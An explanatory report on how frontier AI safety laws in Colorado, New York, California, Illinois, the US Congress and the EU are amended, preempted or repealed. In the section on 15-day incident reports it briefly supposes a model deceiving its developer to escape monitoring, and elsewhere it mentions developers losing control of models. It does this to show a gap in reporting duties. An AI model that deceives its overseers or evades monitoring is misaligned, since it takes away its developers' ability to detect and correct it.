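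Rodriguez introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May, and even Titone co-sponsored it. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction and just under two years after he signed the original.

The task force had started months before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit probably did not cause the rewrite. It may have influenced one part, since the new law left out a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026).

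### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

The new law still gives people some rights when software helps make important decisions about them. A business must tell them that it is using the software. If the decision goes against them, the business has 30 days to explain the software's role. They can correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Developers must give their business customers technical documentation that includes the software's known limitations.

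But the bill removed the general duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk management programmes, impact assessments, yearly reviews and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, objected that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements.

The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is also gentler on companies that break it. The attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. This grace period does not cover knowing or repeated violations. It expires automatically on 1 January 2030, so enforcement will become stricter unless businesses get another bill passed to extend it.

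The replacement starts on 1 January 2027, 11 months after the original Act was first due to take effect. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least 12 more months after the final rules, in a letter by Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Weiser's office kept the date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjusted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection is fair, especially since term limits require Weiser to leave office in January.

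The court's pause on enforcement will probably outlast the start date of Colorado's AI statute, so the statute will probably be in force before Attorney General Weiser can enforce it. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, 1 January, xAI will have until 29 January to file its request, and the judge will then need time to decide.

### How far Colorado's experience applies to frontier laws

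Colorado's Act had far more potential opponents than a frontier safety law has. It applied to employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals that used AI, as well as to the companies that built it. The heaviest duties in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws fall on a handful of very large developers, for which a safety framework is a small expense. One of them, Anthropic, endorsed SB 53 before it passed. A state's whole business community is therefore less likely to oppose a frontier law, although the few companies it covers can afford a lot of lobbying.

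Frontier duties look more vulnerable in another respect. Legislators dropped the parts of the Colorado Act that most resembled frontier safety duties, those requiring companies to look for harm in advance and report what they found to the state. The parts that survived mostly benefit particular people, such as rejected job applicants. A developer's safety framework protects everyone a little, so few people will notice if a legislature weakens the rules for it.

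Colorado also changed its law before anyone had complied with it. As a law's start date approaches, its supporters come under pressure to accept a delay if talks fail. That pressure ends once the law takes effect, because it then stays in force if talks fail. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Illinois audits are more vulnerable to a change like Colorado's, because the legislature has a full regular session before they start in 2028.

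Colorado spent most of the two years reaching agreement on how to change its Act. Once its leaders had agreed on a text, they needed a week to delay the Act and less than two weeks to replace it. A divided legislature can therefore leave a law in place for a long time, but once legislators agree, the procedure for changing it adds little delay.

### New York rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is closer evidence, because it is a frontier safety law and the governor had it rewritten before it took effect. The legislature passed it in June 2025 by 119 to 22 in the Assembly and 58 to 1 in the Senate, well above the two thirds needed to override a veto. An override would still have been difficult, because legislators had gone home for the year and had little desire for a public fight with a governor of their own party.

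A New York governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. Governors get around this by signing a bill after legislative leaders promise to pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments, early the next year. No court would enforce such a promise, but leaders normally keep it because they will want the governor's signature on other bills.

City & State New York (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite. Talks stalled because she treated it as her best offer and legislators would not weaken the bill that much. Legislative leaders eventually secured a somewhat stronger version, and Hochul signed the Act on 19 December. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she argued that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".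 Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

Legislators introduced the amending bill on 6 January 2026. It cleared the second chamber on 11 March, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The rewriting took about nine months from the original vote, and six of those months passed before she signed any version of the bill.

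| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost above $100 million | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Release of dangerous models | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
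| Size of harm covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Dedicated state office | None | An office in the financial regulator, with power to write rules |

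The biggest loss from New York's RAISE Act was the ban on releasing dangerous models. Under the June bill, the attorney general could have argued in court that a developer should not have released a model at all. The final law relies instead on frameworks that developers write themselves. Earlier drafts also included outside audits and whistleblower protections, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final law has neither.

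The final law cut the June bill's fines by 90% and dropped its ban, with no change in who held power. Hochul had a reasonable case for some of the changes. The ban's "unreasonable risk" test was vague for a technology whose dangers experts still dispute, and rules that match California's are easier to follow. The final law also covers smaller disasters than the June bill and adds a dedicated state office.

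Illinois gives its governor a more formal version of this power. The governor can return a bill with specific changes, and it becomes law if a majority in each chamber accepts them. California's governor can only sign or veto, but the threat of a veto can still shape the next bill. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required safety assessments, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. He signed the much milder SB 53 a year later.

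Governors have removed or blocked the most demanding duties on frontier AI developers before they could take effect. The duties that remain may last partly because they require little of developers, so a low repeal rate among these laws would be weak evidence of how long a ban on dangerous releases would last.

### How SB 53 provides for its own revision

California's legislators expected to revise SB 53. They wrote in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might eventually pose catastrophic risks too, and that this might require more legislation. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

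These definitions decide whom the law covers, so a small change to them could have a large effect. For example, raising the revenue threshold from $500 million to $50 billion would free some leading developers from the heaviest duties without changing the duties. The department can only advise, and changing a definition still takes a bill, so the threshold could also become outdated if the legislature ignores good advice.

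Another clause lets developers meet California's incident-reporting duty by following federal rules instead. The state's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's and it aims to deal with catastrophic risk. If the federal standard later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw the designation, and the state's rules apply again.

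The clause is a sensible way to avoid duplicate reports without giving up the state's protection, but it depends on the office noticing when federal standards weaken and acting promptly. It covers only incident reports, so a developer could not use it to avoid publishing a safety framework.

California's leaders were moving towards more regulation in 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state certify independent organisations to check companies' safety claims. On 18 September he also ordered state agencies to recommend new safety plans, which Mills expected to cover outside evaluators, independent checks of safety frameworks and wider incident reporting, including when developers lose control of a model. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor can drop the order. Adding such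 recommendations to SB 53 would take another bill, and opponents could use the negotiations to seek cuts elsewhere in the law.

### Statutes that voters adopt

California voters can pass statutes that are harder for legislators to repeal or weaken than ordinary ones. Citizens can propose such a law by collecting signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, recently more than half a million. If a majority of voters approve it, the state constitution bars legislators from amending or repealing it without another public vote, unless its text allows this. The people who draft an initiative can therefore decide how hard it will be to change.

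The state's privacy law shows why companies care about this. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, gathered enough signatures to put a privacy initiative on the ballot. Legislators offered to pass a privacy statute if he withdrew the initiative, and they passed one within about a week. Technology companies disliked the statute but preferred it to the initiative, partly because they could ask later legislatures to change it. They soon began lobbying for amendments.

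Mactaggart proposed another initiative, Proposition 24, which 56% of voters approved in November 2020. It expanded the 2018 law and created an agency to enforce it. Legislators can amend the law by an ordinary majority with the governor's signature, but only if their changes are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent" of the measure, which is to protect consumers' privacy. They have used this power to strengthen the law, such as by adding data about people's brain activity to the protected categories in 2024. They would need voters' approval to repeal the law or seriously weaken it.

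In 1988 California voters approved insurance controls that legislators could amend only to further the initiative's purposes. Legislators later exempted companies that sell surety bonds, which guarantee that someone will meet an obligation. The state's Supreme Court struck down the exemption in 1995 because it did not further those purposes. Proposition 24 has similar terms, so a court can block an amendment that weakens it even when both chambers and the governor support the change. Legislators can weaken an ordinary statute such as SB 53 without meeting this test.

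An initiative protects its own text better than the rules that officials write under it. Proposition 24 required the new privacy agency to write rules on automated decisions. The agency narrowed its draft in 2025 after industry and Newsom objected, and the final rules take effect on 1 January 2027, more than six years after the vote. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, described what had been in the law until then as "essentially a placeholder". A frontier safety initiative that left all the details to an agency could be delayed and weakened in the same way.

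Companies can write initiatives too. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them treat their drivers as independent contractors. Legislators can change it only with a seven-eighths vote in each chamber, which is almost impossible to get. AI developers could similarly try to use an initiative to replace SB 53 with weaker rules that legislators could not easily strengthen.

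A safety initiative would have to allow for technical change. A threshold of 10^26 operations may make little sense in five years, so a law that only voters could update would suit AI poorly. A rule like Proposition 24's would work better, because legislators could raise or lower the threshold as long as the change served safety. Courts would have to judge whether it did, and a company could sue over a genuine improvement by arguing that it went beyond what voters had approved.

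Of the three states with frontier safety statutes, only California could entrench one by ballot initiative, and the next regular opportunity is in November 2028. New York has no statewide initiatives, and Illinois allows them only for constitutional amendments about the legislature itself. An initiative would not entrench a statute in Colorado either, because the legislature there can amend citizen-proposed statutes like any others.

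## Can Washington cancel state AI statutes, and how durable would a federal statute be?

Congress could stop California, New York and Illinois from enforcing their frontier AI laws by passing a single statute, but a president can't do this with an executive order. Article VI of the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over all state law, including state constitutions and laws that voters adopt. A ballot initiative would therefore protect a California safety law from the state's own legislators but not from Congress.

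### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. The airline deregulation law of 1978, for example, bars states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services. Courts can also find implied preemption in a statute without such a clause if a company cannot obey both the federal and the state law, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if the federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for state ones.

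Federal law can override a state law that obstructs federal policy. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against a driver who had sued Honda because her 1987 car had no airbag. It held that a state-law duty to install airbags would have obstructed federal regulators' deliberate policy of letting carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. No federal statute yet sets safety duties for frontier AI developers, so California's SB 53 has little to conflict with. Courts also tend to presume that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety laws unless it made that purpose clear.

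An executive order can override state law only if it rests on a power the Constitution or Congress has given the president. In 2005 President George W. Bush told state courts to obey a ruling of the International Court of Justice and reconsider the cases of Mexican citizens on death row. Texas refused, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that the president could not make the state's courts comply without authorization from Congress. No statute gives presidents the power to cancel state AI laws. Federal agencies can sometimes preempt state law by making rules, but only on subjects Congress has put under their control.

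Congress cannot order a state to repeal a law. In 2018 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that barred states from legalising sports betting, because it gave orders to state legislatures instead of regulating private people or companies. Congress can instead use a preemption clause, which frees companies from state rules. The state law stays on the books, but officials cannot enforce it, and it may become enforceable again if the federal law ends.

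### The votes a federal statute needs

To become law, a federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate, because opponents can otherwise prolong it to block a final vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. Congress can override a presidential veto with two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

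Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the Associated Press reported (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave an early count of 220 House seats and 53 Senate seats, including two independents, with some races undecided. On those figures, Democrats would need seven Republican senators to end debate on an AI bill, and 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives to override a veto by President Trump. Neither party can pass an AI statute alone before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

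The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill the current Congress has not passed by then expires. If the current AI bills do not pass in the next four weeks or so, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

A Senate majority can avoid the 60-vote rule through budget reconciliation, a procedure for bills that change federal spending, taxes or the debt limit. Both chambers must first agree on a budget resolution, which normally allows one such bill on each subject. The Senate can then pass the bill by a simple majority after at most 20 hours of debate, though the president can still veto it. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that does not affect the budget or whose effect on it is "merely incidental" to its policy aim. The Senate's parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises whether the objection is valid, and overcoming a valid objection takes 60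 votes. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably violate the Byrd rule, because it neither spends nor raises money.

### The moratorium and the December order

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to use. It created no federal duties to replace the state ones. Senators rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, which satisfied the Byrd rule, and then negotiated a five-year version.

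That compromise fell apart, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The vote overstates senators' opposition to preemption, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear that it would lose. By November, Republicans were promoting similar language again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but the final text left it out.

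Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the order told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the federal broadband money not needed for building networks. The order imposed no safety duty to replace the laws it targeted.

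The task force still has to persuade a judge that a state law is invalid, and the president's opposition to the law is not a legal ground. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. That argument has been hard to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law that in practice dictates how farmers in other states house their pigs. Colorado rewrote its law before any court had ruled on the Justice Department's challenge to it.

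The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, tried a different argument. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal regulation would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. In any case, the statement would not bind courts the way a valid rule would. By late November neither the task force nor the commission's theory had produced a court ruling against a state AI law.

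The December order did not stop states from legislating on frontier AI. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois enacted its law the following July. Lawsuits and threats to funding can make a state law more expensive to keep, and may influence how legislators write the next one. But only a federal statute or a court judgment could override SB 53 without California's consent.

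### The bills of 2026

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June it was offering Congress federal rules on children's online safety, digital replicas of real people and age verification in return for blocking state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*. Those rules would not address catastrophic risk, so states with frontier safety duties would have lost those duties in exchange for protections against other harms.

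The bills since June have gone further and would put federal duties on frontier developers in place of state ones.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Federal duties in their place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, reviews by licensed outside bodies | Sponsors turned its frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act |
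| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | State duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, with no time limit | Safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, yearly audits, emergency power to halt a model | In House committees; sponsors are rewriting its preemption clause |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an extent not yet public | Duty to design models to prevent catastrophic risks; power to block a release | Under negotiation in September, with no published text |
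| Anthropic's draft, leaked October 2026 | Some state laws | Outside evaluation; power to block a model through a court | Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption clause |
| House plan of November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Those of the FRONTIER Act | Awaits the new Congress |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that they argued AI policy can last only if both parties write it. The Senate's 60-vote rule strengthens their argument, since a bill that only one party likes rarely passes. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, so the sponsors could not count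 on the president's signature either.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said in a document that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish this from preemption. It would keep state laws on how people use AI systems or how companies offer them to the public. The Future of Privacy Forum expects courts to struggle with this distinction, because a law on chatbots, for instance, may also require changes to how a developer trains the model.

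The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a commission of House Democrats also found it inadequate. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill limited to frontier models. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes this bill as part of the same broader framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July and had not advanced by September.

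The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would impose stricter duties than the June draft. It would cut the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. The commerce secretary could order a developer to stop developing, releasing or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding. Violating either order could cost $10 million a day.

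But the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no three-year limit. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas it covers. The word "new" could be read to mean that duties already in force would survive. The sponsors evidently did not intend that reading, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets.

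Three senators were negotiating the Senate draft in September, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters reporting: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the draft, a company could go to federal court if the government blocked its model. The senators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Thune will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, and Cruz will lose control of the committee, so any deal they reach after that will need Democratic leaders to bring it to a vote.

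Anthropic had been privately circulating its own bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough". Imprecise wording in a preemption clause favours companies, because any of them can sue on the broadest reading and perhaps get enforcement paused while judges decide.

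On 19 November Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption", which Broadband Breakfast describes as part of a rewrite of the FRONTIER Act. The federal law would override weaker state laws but allow more protective ones, much as states can set a minimum wage above the federal one. Trahan's plan is the first of the main federal proposals that would leave stricter state frontier duties in force.

### One national standard or stricter state laws?

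Supporters of a single standard point out that a developer trains a model once for the whole country, and that the model's dangers extend beyond state borders. Complying with several laws adds little burden today because the three frontier laws share most of their wording. That burden could grow, because New York's new office can add its own reporting requirements and California is considering wider ones. The federal government also has classified intelligence about weapons and hostile hackers that no state can match, and this would help it judge a model's dangers.

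A federal law could also demand more than the states do. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire a federally licensed body. That body would examine whether their safeguards were good enough and report at least every six months, while the Illinois audits are only yearly. The bill would also cover a company with only $50 million in revenue over three years if it had spent $1 billion on AI development in that time. The states' heaviest duties would not apply to such a company, even if its models were among the most dangerous.

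Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn today's minimum into a "federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms. Congress has never passed a frontier safety statute, whereas California, New York and Illinois all enacted theirs within ten months, which supports his concern. If a new danger appears after Congress has barred states from acting, no state will be able to respond until Congress acts.

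Between June and July, the sponsors strengthened the federal duties but dropped the time limit on preemption. That could be a good trade for someone who cares mainly about models released in the next two years. It looks worse over ten years, because nobody knows which duties will be needed for the models of 2036, and states would have lost the power to try better ones.

A floor avoids most of this loss, though companies would still face several sets of rules. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. For example, the FRONTIER Act allows fines of $1 million for each day a violation continues, while New York law allows up to $3 million for a repeat violation. If a court treated a continuing failure as one violation under New York law, New York's maximum would be higher for the first two days and the federal maximum would be higher from the fourth day. Congress could reduce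 such disputes by comparing laws duty by duty and letting states enforce theirs until a court rules otherwise.

### What would happen to a 15-day incident report?

Suppose Congress passes the June draft and the president signs it on 1 July 2027, with its duties and three-year preemption clause starting that day. On 1 March 2028 a developer discovers that it briefly lost control of a model and that someone was injured, although the danger has passed. The federal law would override the state reporting deadlines, which would otherwise be 4 March for New York and Illinois and 16 March for California. The developer would instead have until 16 March to report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

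California would lose little in this case, because the federal deadline copies its own. The public would lose more if the incident were a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. The state laws require developers to report certain serious deceptions of this kind, but the June draft does not. For three years, the developer would not have to report such an incident to anyone.

The clause expires on 1 July 2030. SB 53 is still in California's code, so the duty to report to the state should resume without a new vote. The Supreme Court reached that result in 1886 for a Louisiana insolvency law, after Congress repealed the federal bankruptcy act that had suspended it. The federal duty would continue, since only the preemption clause has a time limit. A developer that discovered an incident on 1 March 2031 would again have to tell New York and Illinois by 4 March, and both California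 and the federal centre by 16 March. California could accept the federal report in place of its own only if the federal standard were at least as strict, and it might not be, because it lacks the deception category.

In practice, the return to state law could be less smooth. After three years without reports, California's Office of Emergency Services would have little experience with the models in use by then, and the legislature might have moved the office's staff to other work. The state probably could not fine developers for not reporting during those years, because its law was not in force.

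Congress might also extend the clause. In 1998 it barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. It then kept renewing the ban, with two lapses, and made it permanent in 2016. Extending the AI clause would need 60 Senate votes, so 41 senators could block an extension and let the clause expire. Blocking it would be harder if it were part of a bill to fund the government or the armed forces.

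The FRONTIER Act would create a different gap. It gives a Commerce Department official 180 days to set up the system for incident reports, but it does not delay its preemption clause. For up to six months, federal law could therefore block state reporting duties while developers had nowhere to send federal reports. During that time, developers would still have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours about any incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could close the gap by adding one sentence that keeps state reporting duties in force until the federal system opens.

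### How hard would a federal AI statute be to repeal?

The steps that make a federal AI statute hard to pass would also make it hard to repeal. No party has held 60 Senate seats since February 2010, so even a party that wins the presidency and both chambers usually needs votes from the other party to repeal a statute. A new president can revoke an executive order without anyone else's vote.

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law of 2010, survived such a change of power. Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers in 2017 and had campaigned for years on repealing it. They lacked 60 senators, so they used the budget route, and their last attempt that July failed 49 to 51. In December, however, they used the same route to cut the tax penalty for not having insurance to zero, though the requirement to have insurance stayed in the law.

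Congress did something similar to fuel-economy standards in July 2025, when it cut the fines for carmakers that miss them to zero in the same budget law from which senators had just removed the AI moratorium. A bare majority could try this on a frontier safety statute. The Byrd rule might block it, because AI developers might pay so little in fines that abolishing them would hardly change the budget, whereas carmakers had paid hundreds of millions of dollars. A majority could more easily cut funding for the federal office that reads the incident reports.

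A simple majority of senators could end the 60-vote rule for ordinary bills. Democrats ended it for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. Senators have kept it for ordinary bills so far partly because they expect to be in the minority again.

A federal statute can also make its own duties easy to weaken. The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce, chosen by the commerce secretary, release companies from their duties without a vote in Congress by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. The under secretary would have to go through public comment and keep covering the developers that pose catastrophic risks. The under secretary could not lower the thresholds, so bringing smaller but dangerous developers under the law would take a new statute. The act's requirement for six-monthly assessments would not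 take effect until the under secretary licensed at least one assessor.

The bill has one useful protection against federal inaction. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports and could sue developers themselves, with fines of up to $1 million a day. If the US attorney general brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait, so a federal government that wanted to protect a developer could sue first and settle for a small sum.

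## How is an EU regulation amended, and how quickly can it happen?

The EU amends or repeals a regulation by passing another law, normally through the same procedure as the original. For the AI Act, this is the ordinary legislative procedure. The Act has no expiry date, so the duties it imposes continue if the Commission, the Parliament and the Council cannot agree on a change. They took 37 months to pass the Act, from April 2021 to May 2024, but just over seven months to pass its first amendment.

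### From proposal to law

Article 294 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union sets out the steps, starting with a proposal from the Commission to the Parliament and the Council. Only the Commission can make this proposal, except in a few areas such as police cooperation. A majority of the Parliament's members can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Council can do so with the votes of 14 of the 27 member states, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*. The Commission can refuse either request if it gives reasons. A newly elected Parliament that wanted to repeal the AI Act therefore could not hold a binding vote on repeal until the Commission proposed it.

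The Commission can alter its proposal at any time until the Council acts, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that it can also withdraw a proposal if legislators are about to defeat its purpose. The Council can change a proposal against the Commission's will only if its members agree unanimously. Suppose the Commission proposes to delay a duty by a year, but 26 of the 27 governments would rather abolish it. If the Commission objects, the remaining government can stop them. In practice, the Commission takes part in the negotiations and usually accepts the compromise, so governments seldom need unanimity.

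A bill can go through up to three readings.

| Stage | What the Parliament needs | What the Council needs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | A majority of votes cast to adopt its position | A qualified majority to accept that position or adopt its own | None |
| Second reading | 361 of its 720 members to amend or reject the Council's position | A qualified majority to accept the amendments, or unanimity for any that the Commission opposes | Three months for each institution, plus one if either asks |
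| Conciliation | A majority of its negotiators | A qualified majority of its negotiators | Six weeks to call the meeting and six to agree, plus two each |
| Third reading | A majority of votes cast | A qualified majority | Six weeks, plus two |

The Parliament has more freedom at first reading than at second. At first reading it decides by a majority of votes cast, and abstentions do not count, so a bill can pass with the support of far fewer than half the members. At second reading, opponents need 361 votes to reject or amend the Council's version, regardless of turnout. If the Parliament does nothing for three months, that version becomes law. If the bill goes to conciliation, the Council and the Parliament must both approve the resulting text. If either does not, the bill fails and the existing law remains in force.

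The *Guide to the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* says that first reading has no time limit, so a proposal can wait there for years. The Commission proposed new rules on the privacy of electronic communications in January 2017 and withdrew them in 2025 because the Parliament and the Council had never agreed.

### Three-way talks

Most EU laws pass at first reading because representatives of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission work out a compromise in private meetings called trilogues. The Council then promises in writing to accept the Parliament's position if it matches the compromise. The Parliament votes for that text, and the bill becomes law when the Council approves it.

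The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that negotiators held 973 trilogue meetings under the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP) in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The institutions closed 86% of files at first reading and the rest early in the second. They finished 118 of 415 files without a trilogue, compared with 28 of 401 in the previous term, partly because they used an urgent procedure more often.

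The European Parliamentary Research Service found that files closed at first reading in the 2019–2024 term took 17 months on average, a month less than in the previous term. Files closed at second reading took an average of 39 months in both terms.

The extra reading probably explains only part of the difference, since bills that need one tend to be more contentious. Once the Council has sent its first-reading position to the Parliament, the treaty's deadlines for the remaining steps add up to about 13 and a half months, including all extensions. A file that took the average 39 months must therefore have spent more than two years in first reading. Opponents of a change to the AI Act could stall it at that stage if they had enough votes in either institution to prevent a quick deal.

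### A blocking minority of four countries

Most Council decisions on EU laws require a qualified majority. According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, at least 15 of the 27 member states must vote in favour, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

To block a law on population grounds, a group of states needs at least four members and more than 35% of the EU population. If only Germany, France and Malta opposed a proposal to repeal the AI Act's duties on frontier models, they would meet neither requirement. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427 amending the Council’s Rules of Procedure* (2025) lists the official population shares for 2026 as 18.47% for Germany, 15.18% for France and 0.13% for Malta, a total of 33.78%.

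If Denmark (1.32%) joins them, the opponents represent 35.10% of the population. The other 23 states then represent only 64.90%, and the repeal fails. If Slovakia (1.21%) joins instead, the opponents represent 34.99% and the repeal passes.

The three largest countries, Germany, France and Italy, together have almost 47% of the EU's population, but they need a fourth state to block a law, even one as small as Malta. Any 13 states can also block a law, because they leave only 14 to vote for it. The 13 smallest have less than 10% of the EU's population.

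Under these rules, opponents of the AI Act who rely on national elections will usually have to win several of them over several years. A new German government that wanted to repeal the model duties would need the support of at least 14 other governments, the Commission and the Parliament. One election can still decide a close vote. In the example above, the blocking minority would be lost if Danish voters elected a government that favoured repeal.

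### Why a country cannot opt out alone

A government that loses the vote must still apply the law. Under Article 288 of the treaty, a national parliament cannot exempt its own companies from a regulation. Some countries have opt-outs from policies such as the euro, but they obtained them in treaties that every member state had to ratify. Denmark's and Ireland's opt-outs cover a few of the AI Act's rules on police use of biometric data, but not its duties on models.

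A government also can't shield a developer by declining to enforce those duties, because the Commission enforces them. A government that openly defies EU law can face large fines. In June 2024 the Court of Justice ordered Hungary to pay €200 million for disregarding EU asylum rules, plus €1 million for each further day it failed to comply.

A country can leave the EU, which took Britain almost three years after it gave notice. Leaving would do little to free the country's companies from the AI Act, because the Act applies to any developer that offers a model on the EU market.

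### The AI Omnibus

The demand to amend the AI Act came mostly from leaders who were already in office when the EU adopted it. In October 2024 the heads of government called for action on two reports about Europe's economy, one by Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. The next month they asked for a "simplification revolution". By June 2026 the Commission had responded with ten "omnibus" packages, each amending several laws, according to the European External Action Service's *Artificial Intelligence*. Ursula von der Leyen was president of the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed to change it. The Commission's exclusive right to propose laws did little to protect the Act once the Commission's own priorities had changed.

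There was also a practical reason to delay the Act's rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that selects job applicants. The rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies were supposed to be able to show compliance by following technical standards. But the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline. Many governments were also late in choosing the authorities that would enforce the rules.

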